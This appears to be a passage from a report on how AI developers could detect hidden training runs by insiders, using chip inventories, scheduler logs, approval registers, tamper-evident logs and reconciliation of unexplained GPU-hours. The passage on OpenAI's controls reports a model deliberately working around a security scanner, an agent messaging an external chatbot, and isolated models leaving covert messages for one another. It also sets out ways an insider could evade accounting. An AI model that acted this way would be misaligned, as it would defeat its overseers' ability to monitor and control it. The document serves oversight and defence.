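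Epoch AI's own attempts at this kind of check have had uneven results. Its estimates for OpenAI at the end of 2025 were close, at 1.74 million H100-equivalents from power and 1.64 million from spending. For the end of 2024 they were further apart, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, yet OpenAI estimated that Anthropic ended the year with about three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added capacity late in the year, paid less for its chips or used less efficient ones, or that the accounting differed. All of these explanations are plausible, which makes it hard to find a hidden cluster from totals.

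The check works far better inside the company, because an auditor with the contracts knows each price and can divide each invoice by it. At a fixed $2 per H100-hour, a 30-day invoice of $144 million pays for 72 million GPU-hours, or 100,000 chips running all month. If the list shows only 90,000 chips at that supplier, the missing 10,000 amount to 7.2 million GPU-hours, slightly more than the 10²⁵ FLOP run needs. The auditor would still have to rule out deposits, credits and storage charges before calling this a discrepancy, but those are bookkeeping questions with definite answers.

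### Adding up different kinds of chips

Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, Anthropic states. A single total needs all of these in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI bases on 8-bit peak speeds. Amazon's Trainium2 has a peak of 1,299 trillion operations a second and the H100 has a peak of 1,979 trillion:

1,299 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.66 H100-equivalents per Trainium2

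Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 Amazon had deployed about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at an Indiana campus that is part of Project Rainier, which Amazon reportedly built for Anthropic. If each Trainium2 counts as about 0.66 of an H100, these chips come to about 460,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's figure of 470,000. By comparison, one GB200 counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents.

The ratio compares speeds on paper, and the chips' relative speeds on real jobs may differ. Suppose that a typical job reached 40% of peak speed on an H100 but only 30% on a Trainium2. Each Trainium2 would then do the work of about 0.49 H100s, and the campus would equal about 345,000 H100s. The difference of roughly 115,000 H100-equivalents comes to over 80 million GPU-hours in a month, which is more than the example 10²⁶ FLOP run uses and would be enough to obscure a hidden job of that size.

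Most of the search doesn't need the conversion. The 700,000 chips can supply 504 million Trainium2-hours in 30 days, and the jobs in the log should account for those hours in the same unit. Dean and Larsen's proposed log records the chip type for every job, so a developer could compare available and logged hours separately for each type and convert only the final results for a combined report. They also propose that developers publish the conversion ratios. Somebody outside the teams that use the chips should set those ratios in advance, because a low ratio for one type of chip makes any unexplained time on it look smaller.

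### What a cloud company can see

Heim and colleagues argue that cloud companies could act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. They could keep records of how much compute each customer uses, verify some of what customers report, and withhold chips from a customer that breaks the rules. The model is partly banking, where the law already makes private firms keep records and watch for crime. (Rules that make cloud companies identify their customers follow the same idea.)

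A cloud company can do much of this without reading a customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues think it could total a customer's compute and could probably use billing information and basic technical data to tell a large training run from inference. It would need direct access to the code and data to tell what kind of data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such details without revealing anything else, but they say this needs more research and development.

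When investigating an insider, cloud companies are a good source for how much compute a developer's account used, but a poor one for its purpose. A cloud company may be able to confirm that the account ran something resembling training on 10,000 chips for a month, but it doesn't know whether the developer's board approved the job. It probably doesn't know which employee started the job either, since its customer is the developer.

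The check is even weaker where the cloud company and the developer are the same firm, as at Google, because the people who hold the records answer to the same chief executive as the researchers. Heim and colleagues want their proposed rules to apply here too, so that a developer can't escape them by classing its use as internal or failing to name itself as a customer. The rules would guarantee that the records exist, but an outside auditor would still have to check them at their source, with the staff who run the data centres.

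Suppliers that have invested in a developer seem more trustworthy as witnesses against a rogue insider than against a company that is collectively breaking the law. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and they also compete with it and buy its products, as Forlini reports. If Anthropic hid a training run from a regulator, an investor that reported it could damage the value of its own stake. But if an executive hid a run from Anthropic's board, the investor would usually want the board to know. Anthropic also has a legitimate reason to tell these suppliers as little as possible, because they are competitors. It warns in its prospectus that they may gain insight into its business and compute needs.

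### Jobs spread across sites and suppliers

If a developer divides a 10²⁶ FLOP run equally among four cloud companies, each company sees a customer use about 24,000 chips for a month to perform 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. None has the other three companies' invoices, so none can tell that the whole run is four times as large.

Developers also commonly divide work among suppliers. Anthropic has built software that assigns jobs to chips across its cloud suppliers, partly to save money and partly to avoid depending on any one of them. The only complete record of where the work went may therefore be the developer's own, which is the record an insider is best placed to alter. An auditor needs to add up every supplier's figures for the same period and compare the total with that record.

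Separate jobs have always been easy to spread across sites, and the need for fast connections is becoming less of an obstacle to spreading out a single training run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reviews a family of methods called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the sites average their changes. These methods need so much less communication that an internet connection thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre may be enough. When Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, was trained with a related method, the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing rather than waiting for data. Covenant-72B is about seven times the size of the largest model in the distributed runs mentioned earlier, which had up to 10 billion parameters.

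Rahman built a simulator to estimate how much further this could go. It assumes ordinary home internet speeds and at most 16 H100-equivalents per site, the registration limit in the treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Rahman works. Under those conditions, a 10²⁵ FLOP run would need about $31 million of hardware. Training at that scale over the same slow connection costs about three times as much as in a single cluster. A 10²⁶ FLOP run would need $3.8 billion of hardware, because efficiency drops steeply as the number of sites grows. Distributed training would also produce worse models for the same FLOP. Rahman estimates that the distributed 10²⁵ FLOP run would only match a well-planned run of 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in one place.

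These are extrapolations from published experiments, and nobody has publicly demonstrated a run of that size on such small sites. An AI developer has much less need for them, though, because its sites hold thousands of chips and can have fast connections. In a 2025 study cited by Rahman, Sevilla and Troynikov judged it technically feasible to train one model across 23 large data centres joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The safest assumption for compute accounting is that distance no longer prevents two clusters from working on the same model.

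Rahman recommends four countermeasures. Chip tracking follows the hardware, so it still works when the chips are far apart. Forensic accounting examines spending, which is higher for a scattered run than for a concentrated one. Whistleblowing may become more likely, since more sites usually mean more staff who might wonder what a cluster is for. Rahman would also require registration of any cluster above a set computing speed or a set amount of chip memory. The memory limit matters because small sites struggle to hold a large model, and a rule based only on speed would let developers use slower chips with plenty of memory to make up for that. A determined and well-funded group might still evade all four.

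Chip tracking and forensic accounting are the methods an insider at a developer can apply most directly, because they use the same delivery records and invoices as the chip list. Registration thresholds exist mainly because governments can't reasonably keep track of every small server in a country. A developer listing its own chips can include all of them, so it doesn't need a threshold.

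## Recording jobs and tying them to approved projects

A complete list of a developer's chips gives the number of GPU-hours it had available. The developer then needs a record of the jobs that used those hours, and a way to check whether each job had approval from someone authorized to give it. Scheduling software already produces most of the job record, but it has no reliable field for who approved a job or why.

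### What schedulers and cloud bills already record

Slurm is an open-source scheduler that many research clusters use. For each job, its accounting database stores the user who submitted it, the account it ran under, the machines and chips it held, when it started and ended, and whether it finished or failed. An account here is a label for a group or project, separate from anyone's login. Slurm counts processors and memory by default, but administrators have to configure it to count GPUs or save the script that launched each job.

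Kubernetes, another open-source system, started out running web services. OpenAI has described using it to manage research workloads, with rules that limit what each user can do and which networks each workload can reach. Kubernetes is a worse source of job history than Slurm because it eventually deletes its records of finished work, and its event messages expire after an hour by default. It can log every request and who made it, but only if an administrator sets that up. A developer that relies on Kubernetes has to copy these records to more permanent storage.

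A cloud bill lists the customer's account, the type of machine, the hours and the price. Customers can label machines with a project name that appears on the bill, but the cloud company doesn't check whether the label is true. If a developer rents 10,000 chips for a year, the bill may show only the rental and not the jobs run on those chips.

Scheduler records needn't include a job's purpose, model, data or approver. Schedulers have fields for comments and labels, but users can type anything in them. The scheduler records who held the chips, but not necessarily every program that ran on them. For example, an engineer could reserve 960 chips for three days and run several unrelated programs.

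Inference is even harder to track. A job that serves a model to staff may run for weeks and answer requests from thousands of people, but the scheduler records it as a single entry under the name of the team that runs the service. Finding out who used the model, and for what, requires a separate log of requests.

### The fields that Dean and Larsen would log

Dean and Larsen propose a single database that covers both jobs and requests. Every entry has a number of GPU-hours, and the other fields depend on the type of work:

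| Field | Research and development | External inference | Internal inference | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip type and time window | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User | Owner | API key or login | API key | Owner |
| Model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data | Code and datasets | Tokens | Tokens | Tokens |
| Transcript | No | Unless under zero data retention | Unless under zero data retention | Unless the input is under zero data retention |
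| Whether it feeds into training | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Links | Jobs and agents it started, and the agent that started it | None | Research jobs it launched | Jobs it monitors |

External inference serves customers, while internal inference is the company's own use of its models, including coding agents, evaluations and the answers that models generate during reinforcement learning. Monitoring means running AI systems that check other jobs for misuse. An API key is a code that identifies who is sending requests to a model. Under zero data retention, the company keeps no copy of the prompts and answers.

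With the chip type and time window, a checker can add up the chips recorded for all jobs running at any hour and see whether the total for any type exceeds the number that exist. The times also help find the split jobs that Seferis and Fist worry about. The user field gives a running total for each person. The model field shows who has been using an unreleased model and how heavily.

For a research job, a checker can compare the code and datasets with the stated purpose. If someone files a job as a safety evaluation but it loads a training script and a dataset that nobody has reviewed, a checker should inspect it. Transcripts are probably the best evidence of misuse of an existing model, because they contain what the person asked for. The training field shows when one model's answers became training data for another, which is one way a secret loyalty could pass between models. The monitoring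 links show which jobs had no monitor.

Research jobs have no model field, which is the biggest gap for catching an insider. One research job in Dean and Larsen's sample database lists a training script and a dataset but no model. It used 96,000 GB200 hours, or about 243,000 H100-equivalent hours, enough for three of the 10²³ FLOP fine-tunes described earlier. The entry should record the weights the job saved as well as those it started from, so that every new version of a model can be traced to the version it came from.

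The exemption for zero data retention is also too broad for internal use. Customers pay for that privacy, but an executive who applied it to their own requests would leave a record of only a key, a model name and a token count. A developer could limit the exemption to a few legally sensitive tasks and have someone outside the requester's team approve each one.

The fields Dean and Larsen propose don't include an approval, so a developer that wants to catch unauthorised work needs a second record to compare with the log. Dean and Larsen write that they aren't very confident in any given detail of their proposal.

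### The register of approved projects

An approvals register is a list of projects that named people have authorised. Each job's log entry should include the code of one project on the register. The example below is for a small fine-tuning job.

| Register entry | Example | A job needs checking if |
|---|---|---|
| Project | R-204 | It has no code, or one that isn't on the register |
| Owner | A research lead, by name | The person who submitted it isn't on the owner's team |
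| Approver | A director from another team, by name | The owner approved it, or someone who reports to the owner did |
| Purpose | Train model M to refuse requests for malware | Its code or data don't fit |
| Model access | May load M and save new versions in one folder | It loads other weights or saves elsewhere |
| Budget | 80,000 GPU-hours | The project's total goes over |
| Expiry | 30 November | It is still running on 1 December |

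Software can check every row except the purpose, which takes some judgement. An AI classifier could sort the easy cases, but a person should look at large jobs and any job that changes the weights of the company's best model.

The approver matters most when the owner is senior. A chief executive can get a subordinate to approve almost anything, so a board member should at least receive the entry for any project the executive owns or requested. Confidential projects also need entries, because otherwise an insider could avoid the register by calling a project confidential. The company can let only a few people read the purpose field and keep the code, owner, chips and hours visible to the people who check the accounts.

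### One job from request to closed record

Suppose the research lead wants to run the fine-tune in the table. She files a request that names the model, the dataset and the 80,000 GPU-hours. The director from the other team approves it, and the register records the time of approval. An administrator then creates an account called R-204 in Slurm, adds three engineers to it and sets a limit of 4.8 million GPU-minutes, which is the same budget in Slurm's units. Slurm can gradually discount past use when it applies limits, which would slowly refill the budget, so the administrator has to turn this off.

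One of the engineers requests 960 chips for up to 72 hours. Slurm checks that he belongs to the account and, if configured to do so, that the job could finish within the remaining budget. A machine failure ends the job after nine hours, when it has used 8,640 GPU-hours. He submits a second job, which loads the last weights the first one saved and finishes after 60 hours, using another 57,600 GPU-hours. The log now has two entries under R-204, linked by the saved weights, that total 66,240 GPU-hours.

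To close the project, the lead records the result and where the new weights are. Someone outside her team compares the log with the register, checks that all new weights are in the approved folder, and has the account shut. Shutting the account is easy to neglect. If it stayed open, someone could use the 13,760 GPU-hours left in R-204's budget to run more than 300 of the 42-GPU-hour fine-tunes mentioned earlier, and those jobs would look approved.

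### Gates that already exist at OpenAI

A developer doesn't have to invent all these approvals. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the handling of a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model has to pass a safety review that evaluates both the model and its safeguards before it moves from one stage to the next.

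During research, the model runs in isolated environments. Once staff can use it for ordinary work, it may have access to the internet and to OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before giving staff access, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easy it is to monitor, partly by replaying records of its staff's past coding work.

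The register's model-access field could record the result of the review. A model that had passed only the research stage would be available only to jobs in isolated environments, and the field would change on the date of the review. If an executive began using the model for other work a month before the review, the job would not match the register.

The Japanese report adds that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The division of power in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 is less reassuring, because the advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board committee provides oversight. If the insider is one of those leaders, only the committee is above them in the process. The register should therefore keep the advisory group's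 recommendation beside the final decision, so that the committee can see when leaders overruled the group.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI is still working on the framework and calls full safety cases an aspiration. If this becomes a requirement, the scheduler could enforce it by refusing to continue any run whose register entry has no such document attached.

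OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, already in use, that tracks every research job that runs a model to get outputs, whether for training, evaluation or data processing, and stops those outputs within 35 seconds of a decision to halt the job. *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that the monitoring system sends Control Room the job's ID. When the job next requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request if it doesn't. The software also blocks requests by default if Control Room fails or someone tampers with it. The system covers all research jobs on frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to other models.

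The same check could enforce the register by revoking a job's permission when its approval expired or its budget ran out. But it works only on jobs that request output from a model. Reinforcement learning does this constantly, while fine-tuning on a fixed dataset doesn't have to, so a covert fine-tune might avoid the check entirely. OpenAI built Control Room to stop models that misbehave. Its ability to restrain a senior insider would depend on who can give a job permission to run.

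People can also respond much more slowly than the software. On 20 September, an agent in training sent a message to an external chatbot through a misconfigured network service. Monitoring caught it within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job, according to 日本時事新聞. A register that named someone with the authority to stop each project's jobs would at least make clear who had to decide.

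### When AI agents start most of the jobs

The log becomes harder to interpret when AI agents submit jobs. OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on one mathematics problem, the Navier–Stokes equations, and it cites such large set-ups as a reason for strict controls on research. It also notes that models in training take large numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually. If agents like these can start jobs under one shared login, the scheduler may record thousands of jobs under the same user.

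Dean and Larsen's links are meant to let a checker trace a research job to the agent that started it, then to whatever started that agent, and so on until the chain reaches a person. If the chain ends at an agent, a deleted account or an employee who has left, the job has no accountable owner and the scheduler should stop it.

The simplest rule is that each new agent inherits its parent's project code and gets its budget out of its parent's. An agent with 10,000 GPU-hours could start 40 others with 200 each and would have 2,000 left for itself. However many agents there were, their total use could not exceed what a person had approved. An agent also shouldn't be able to create or approve a project. If a chief executive were surrounded by obedient AI systems, approval from one of them would add no independent check.

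A checker needs to look at the whole chain of jobs and what it produced, because approving each job separately can miss what the jobs do together. In July 2026 OpenAI paused internal deployment of a new model that had deliberately worked around a security scanner. Each of the model's steps could look acceptable, but the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. Similarly, one agent might generate some training data, another might run a small fine-tune and a third might copy the result to a server, all within their budgets.

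The links can also be incomplete, because they show which agent started a job but not who asked it to. 日本時事新聞 reports that in another incident that month, OpenAI models that were supposed to be isolated from one another left messages in an internal service for storing software packages. If one agent used such a channel to persuade another to start a job, the log would trace the job to the wrong person.

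The chain still has to end at a person, because a board can question or dismiss a person, a court can punish one, and a person can object or report what they have seen. To be accountable in practice, that person has to know what is running in their name. A weekly list of jobs, with anything large or unusual at the top, would help. It would also help an honest employee notice if an insider had been running agents under their name.

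### Weak entries and editable logs

A register is easy to defeat if its projects are vague. Almost any dataset would fit the purpose of a project called "general research", and a large enough compute budget would hide a fine-tuning run. Researchers need some room for unplanned experiments, so the developer can't abolish such projects, but it could cap the size of each job that uses one, at perhaps 700 GPU-hours, and limit each person's monthly total.

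Shared accounts make it hard to tell who ran a job, even in well-meant designs. In Dean and Larsen's sample database, the owner of the monitoring job is "safeguards", which appears to be a team. If 30 people can use that name, the entry only narrows a search to those 30, and each of them can deny running the job. Automated services need their own accounts, but each account can have one named person responsible for it at any given time, and each employee can have a separate key.

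Old approvals can stay usable long after a project ends, partly because a scheduler normally checks permission when a job starts. A job that starts the day before its approval expires could run for weeks, and Kubernetes can restart a service automatically whenever it stops. The developer should check running jobs against the register every day, or every few minutes for jobs that use its most capable models. Owners will complain when a useful service stops because somebody forgot to renew its approval, so they should get a warning a week or two before the approval expires. Extensions should need the same approver as the original request.

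The most serious weakness is that the people who run the computers can often edit the records. Slurm keeps its accounting records in an ordinary database, and anyone with enough access can change a job's owner or delete its entry. Slurm can also delete old entries automatically after a period that administrators choose. The register of approved projects has the same weakness, since an insider could run a job and add a backdated approval later.

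An append-only log makes it much harder to tamper with job records. Users can add entries but can't change or delete old ones, so they correct mistakes by adding new entries. One way to enforce this is to include in each entry a hash, a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An administrator could recalculate every later hash to hide the change, but this fails if someone else has kept a copy of yesterday's last hash.

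Some storage services can also lock files for a set period. Under Amazon's strictest setting, even the main account holder can't delete a locked file early without closing the whole account.

A separate team should hold its own copy of the log and the register. The copy should be updated as each job starts and ends, because a monthly transfer would give an insider weeks to edit the original. The team needs its own administrators and shouldn't report to the head of research or infrastructure. If the concern extends to the chief executive, a board committee or an outside firm should have a copy too. The holders can then compare versions automatically and look for gaps. For example, Slurm numbers jobs in order, so any missing number should be investigated, though the cause is sometimes innocent.

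These protections preserve whatever was in the log when the copy was made. They don't cover a job that bypassed the scheduler, because the log has no entry for it.

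## Reconciling recorded use against capacity

A job that bypasses the scheduler still occupies chips. To find it, the developer has to start from all the GPU-hours its chips could have supplied and subtract everything it can explain:

capacity = idle and unavailable time + jobs tied to approved projects + residual

Capacity comes from the list of chips. Idle and unavailable time is the time when no job held a chip because it was broken, under maintenance or waiting for work. Every term is in GPU-hours, so a chip that a job held for an hour counts as one GPU-hour, however fast it ran.

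### Why the log can't supply the capacity figure

A developer needs a capacity total that doesn't change when someone edits the log. Suppose it instead calculated capacity from the log, by adding up the jobs and the gaps between them. If someone deleted a job that had held 10,000 chips for a month, the residual would still be zero, because the job's 7.2 million GPU-hours would be counted as a gap.

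Even honest people struggle to get a complete total from logs alone. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026), a paper on a biology project that used Slurm, reports 23,091 chip-hours of tracked computing as a lower bound, because one old set of records can no longer be queried and the count omits other users' jobs and some jobs with uninformative names. The surviving logs don't show how many hours are missing.

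Idle time has to be measured separately, because otherwise any chip without a logged job will look idle. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) describes sampling each GPU's activity every minute and treating a machine as idle if it stays below 5% utilisation for half an hour. An administrator might be able to tamper with those readings. Baker and colleagues suggest counting active chip-hours with electricity meters on the power supply to each server, and protecting the meters with cameras and tamper-evident packaging.

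### A month at the example developer

The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic for the developer with 500,000 H100-equivalents.

| | GPU-hours in 30 days | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 360 million | 100% |
| Idle or down | 25.2 million | 7% |
| Jobs tied to approved projects | 313.2 million | 87% |
| Residual | 21.6 million | 6% |

The residual is equivalent to 30,000 chips running all month. At the earlier rate of 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour, the largest training run it could hold is:

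21.6 million × 1.44 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This assumes one person could use all the unexplained hours for a single run, which is unlikely. But training at 8-bit precision could roughly double the size of the run.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵. Today, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP can train a much more capable model than it could then. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, with 49 billion parameters in use for each token. By the six-operations rule, that comes to just under 10²⁵ FLOP before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek estimated that the model's reasoning was three to six months behind that of the best models at the time. The example developer's residual for one month would be enough compute for three such runs.

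Six per cent of capacity is enough for a run this large partly because the fleet is so large. At a developer with 10,000 chips, the same percentage would allow a run of only about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. With a fleet the size Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI at the end of 2025, it would allow about 10²⁶ FLOP.

A finished model accounts for only a small part of a research budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs for all the models OpenAI released took about 10% of its spending on research compute in 2024. The figures were 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works could copy the result for a fraction of the original cost. An insider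 who can read the company's experiments is even better placed to do so.

### Three comparisons, in order

The developer should first compare capacity with the log. In the example month, 25.2 million GPU-hours were idle or down, so jobs must have held the other 334.8 million. If the log contains only 327.6 million, then 7.2 million GPU-hours have no recorded user, which is enough for a 10²⁵ FLOP run. This comparison can reveal a job that bypassed the scheduler or a deleted log entry, but not work on chips missing from the list.

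*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a similar check for cloud companies. Each company would add up a customer's jobs, compare the total with the chip-hours it billed, and report twice a year to the US export-control agency or an accredited auditor.

The next step is to compare the log with the approvals register. If 313.2 million of the 327.6 million logged GPU-hours belong to approved projects, 14.4 million remain without approval. These hours make up two thirds of the residual but are probably easier to explain than the rest, because each log entry should be traceable to an account and usually to a person. The comparison catches logged jobs that were never approved or that continued after their approval expired, but it misses jobs logged under another project's code.

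The last comparison, of actual use against each project's budget, covers hours the developer has already counted as explained. It can expose a secret job filed under a real project only if the job pushes the project over budget.

The insider may therefore be able to hide more compute in generous budgets than in the residual. Suppose the example developer's approved budgets for the month total 390 million GPU-hours because teams ask for more than they need. The unused part is 76.8 million GPU-hours, which is over three times the residual and enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run, provided the insider can find chips to run it on.

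All three comparisons would also miss a secret job if someone hid it by overstating the size of a legitimate one, so the records still need checking against physical evidence.

### Timing errors and double counting

Some jobs run from one month into the next. Suppose a job holds 20,000 chips for the last six days of one month and the first four of the next. It uses 2.88 million GPU-hours in the first month and 1.92 million in the second. If the developer counts the whole job in the month it finishes, recorded use will be 2.88 million GPU-hours too low in the first month and too high by the same amount in the second.

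The false gap in the first month will waste time, but the surplus in the second is more dangerous because it could cancel out a hidden job of up to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The remedy is to split each job's usage at midnight on the last day of the month and to include jobs that are still running. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* includes such jobs, listing 656 chip-hours from seven that were unfinished when the researchers took their snapshot.

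All the records also have to use the same clock. If a 20,000-chip cluster keeps local time and the other records are eight hours ahead, 160,000 GPU-hours can be counted in the wrong month, which is more than twice what a 10²³ FLOP fine-tune needs.

Double counting is worse because it can shrink the residual every month. A job may hold a chip that is doing nothing, for instance while waiting for data. That hour then counts as idle in the activity readings and as used in the log. If this happened for 5% of the approved hours in the example, the developer would subtract 15.7 million GPU-hours twice, and the residual would appear to be 5.9 million instead of 21.6 million. In this account, a chip should therefore count as idle only when no job holds it.

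The same hour of chip time can also appear under both a reservation and the jobs that ran inside it. In reinforcement learning, a training job may get its model outputs from a separate inference service, so a careless count could include the service's chips under both the job and the service.

One way to prevent this is to keep a table with one row per chip per hour and allow only one label per row. The example developer would need 360 million rows a month, which an ordinary database can handle. Two jobs assigned to the same row would show up as a conflict instead of being hidden in a total. Jobs that share a chip or change over partway through an hour would need rows that cover part of a chip or part of an hour.

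Other mistakes enlarge the residual. A job that holds 960 chips for 60 hours uses 57,600 GPU-hours, but a count that ignores the number of chips would record only 60. Records also get lost. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports that no accounting record survived for 8 of the 1,280 tasks in one set of experiments. The same share of the example developer's logged hours would be about 2 million GPU-hours, enough for nearly 30 of the 10²³ FLOP fine-tunes.

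### Showing that too little is left

A large developer is unlikely to get its residual to zero, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that it doesn't have to. Under the treaty the paper considers, which limits the size of training runs, a data centre's operator would show that enough of its chip time went to permitted work, then argue that the remaining unverified hours or operations are too few for a violation.

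The example developer could use this argument for its month if the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, because its residual could hold less than a third of a run that size. The argument wouldn't work for a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, and certainly not for a 10²³ FLOP fine-tune.

Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that declared and actual work can differ, which complicates the argument. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so an operator might declare 10²⁵ FLOP for a run in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A dishonest operator could claim to have repeated calculations and use the extra operations for something else.

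Baker and colleagues suggest dealing with this cautiously by crediting a job with only the GPU-hours it would have needed if it had run very efficiently. If a 10²⁵ FLOP run reached 40% utilisation and the checker assumed 50%, the checker would credit 5.6 million GPU-hours and put the other 1.4 million in the residual.

This could be very hard on an honest developer. If every approved job in the example ran at 40% and the checker assumed 50%, the residual would rise from 21.6 million GPU-hours to 84.2 million, which is 23% of capacity. To address this, Baker and colleagues suggest assuming an efficiency that developers can achieve in practice, or helping developers reach the assumed one.

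### Evidence that chips could not have taken part

Scher and Thiergart instead propose negative evidence, which shows that some chips could not have been part of a large run, whatever else they were doing. Their main example divides chips into "pods" of 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. Serving a model to users only requires a pod to receive and send text, whereas training a large model jointly with other pods normally requires exchanging updates to all the model's weights.

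For Llama 3.1-405B, Scher and Thiergart calculate that ordinary training needs about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction, while text needs about 85 kilobytes a second. They assume that better methods of distributed training could cut the training figure 10,000-fold, to 13 megabytes a second. A limit of 125 kilobytes a second (one megabit) would still leave room for the text but would slow even this more efficient training about 100-fold. Inspectors could check the connections with visits and cameras, without seeing any code, and repeated calculations wouldn't affect the check.

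If half of the example developer's unexplained hours were on chips in such pods, the other half would be enough for a run of only about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

But one pod is enough for a smaller job. Its 128 chips supply about 92,000 GPU-hours in 30 days, and the 10²³ FLOP fine-tune needs only 69,000. The limits are therefore good evidence against a large secret model, but they provide no evidence against a secret fine-tune of an existing one. Scher and Thiergart add that further progress in distributed training could make the limits less effective, and that the limits might not slow a method that spends most of its compute on generating training data. The limits could also prevent legitimate work with images or video.

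At one megabit a second, loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow short periods of fast connection, perhaps every 48 hours. How well the speed limit works against an insider then depends a lot on who controls the switch to the fast connection.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing a second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with each AI chip to verify claims about what the chip did. By combining these claims, a developer could prove that no model above a certain size had ever been trained on a given set of chips. This would be much stronger evidence than a monthly account, but it needs hardware that developers don't yet have.

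### When the residual adds up over months

The example developer could truthfully report every month that too little compute remained for a 10²⁶ FLOP run. After four months, the residuals would total 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run can last several months, so Scher and Thiergart's argument holds only if it covers the longest time a hidden run might take.

To rule out an undisclosed run of 10²⁶ FLOP over six months, the average monthly residual would have to stay below 11.6 million GPU-hours, or 3.2% of capacity. The safety margin that Baker and colleagues suggest would lower this limit to 1.6%. The example developer's residual is 6% of capacity, well above both limits.

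Adding up unexplained hours across months exaggerates what an insider could do, since the hours have to be usable together. A large training run would be very awkward to assemble from twenty-minute fragments across dozens of clusters, but easy with several thousand chips in one building for a week at a time. The accounts should therefore record the place and time of every unexplained hour. The developer should correct a past month's residual when someone explains a discrepancy, but it shouldn't write off an hour merely because the month has ended.

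Baker and colleagues suggest that enforcers could deter a cheat from combining several ambiguous violations by imposing part of a penalty for ambiguous findings, or by imposing the penalty with some probability. A company might do something equivalent by cutting a cluster's research allocation until its managers explain the missing hours.

Fixed reporting periods make accumulated use harder to see because they can split a run between reports. Suppose a hidden 10²⁶ FLOP run lasts from April to September and the developer reports in June and December. Each report will include about 35 million of the run's 69 million GPU-hours. If the developer instead calculated a rolling six-month total at the end of every month, the September total would include the whole run.

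A rolling total could also reveal the six-month 10²⁵ FLOP run, which takes about 1.2 million GPU-hours a month. If random errors in the monthly account are typically around 0.9 million GPU-hours, one month's excess is weak evidence of a hidden run. The total of independent errors typically grows with the square root of the number of months, so it would be about 2.2 million after six months, while the hidden run would have used 6.9 million. That excess would be hard to attribute to chance.

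This works only if the developer knows what the residual would be without the hidden job. If it compares each month's residual with the usual 6%, a hidden job that started before the accounting began will already be included in that 6%. The developer therefore has to explain the usual residual as well as any change in it.

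## Failed runs, idle chips and pooled capacity

Even a developer with nothing to hide will struggle to explain some of its compute. Jobs crash, researchers abandon experiments, broken machines wait for repair, and teams borrow each other's chips. Some of the chip-hours involved have no recorded user. More of them have a user and a project but no result, and an insider could describe a secret job the same way.

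### Crashed and cancelled jobs

Several operators of large clusters have published records of how their jobs end. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) covers 96,260 jobs that Microsoft's teams ran over 75 days in late 2017. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu and colleagues, 2024) covers six months of 2023 at Shanghai AI Laboratory, on 4,704 Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 4 million jobs over 11 months on two Meta clusters with 24,000 A100s in total.

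These records are old, and the Microsoft one predates large language models. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a newer cluster in Japan, whose 800 H100s all served a single medical language-model project until March 2025.

| Study | Cluster | Completed | Failed | Cancelled by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
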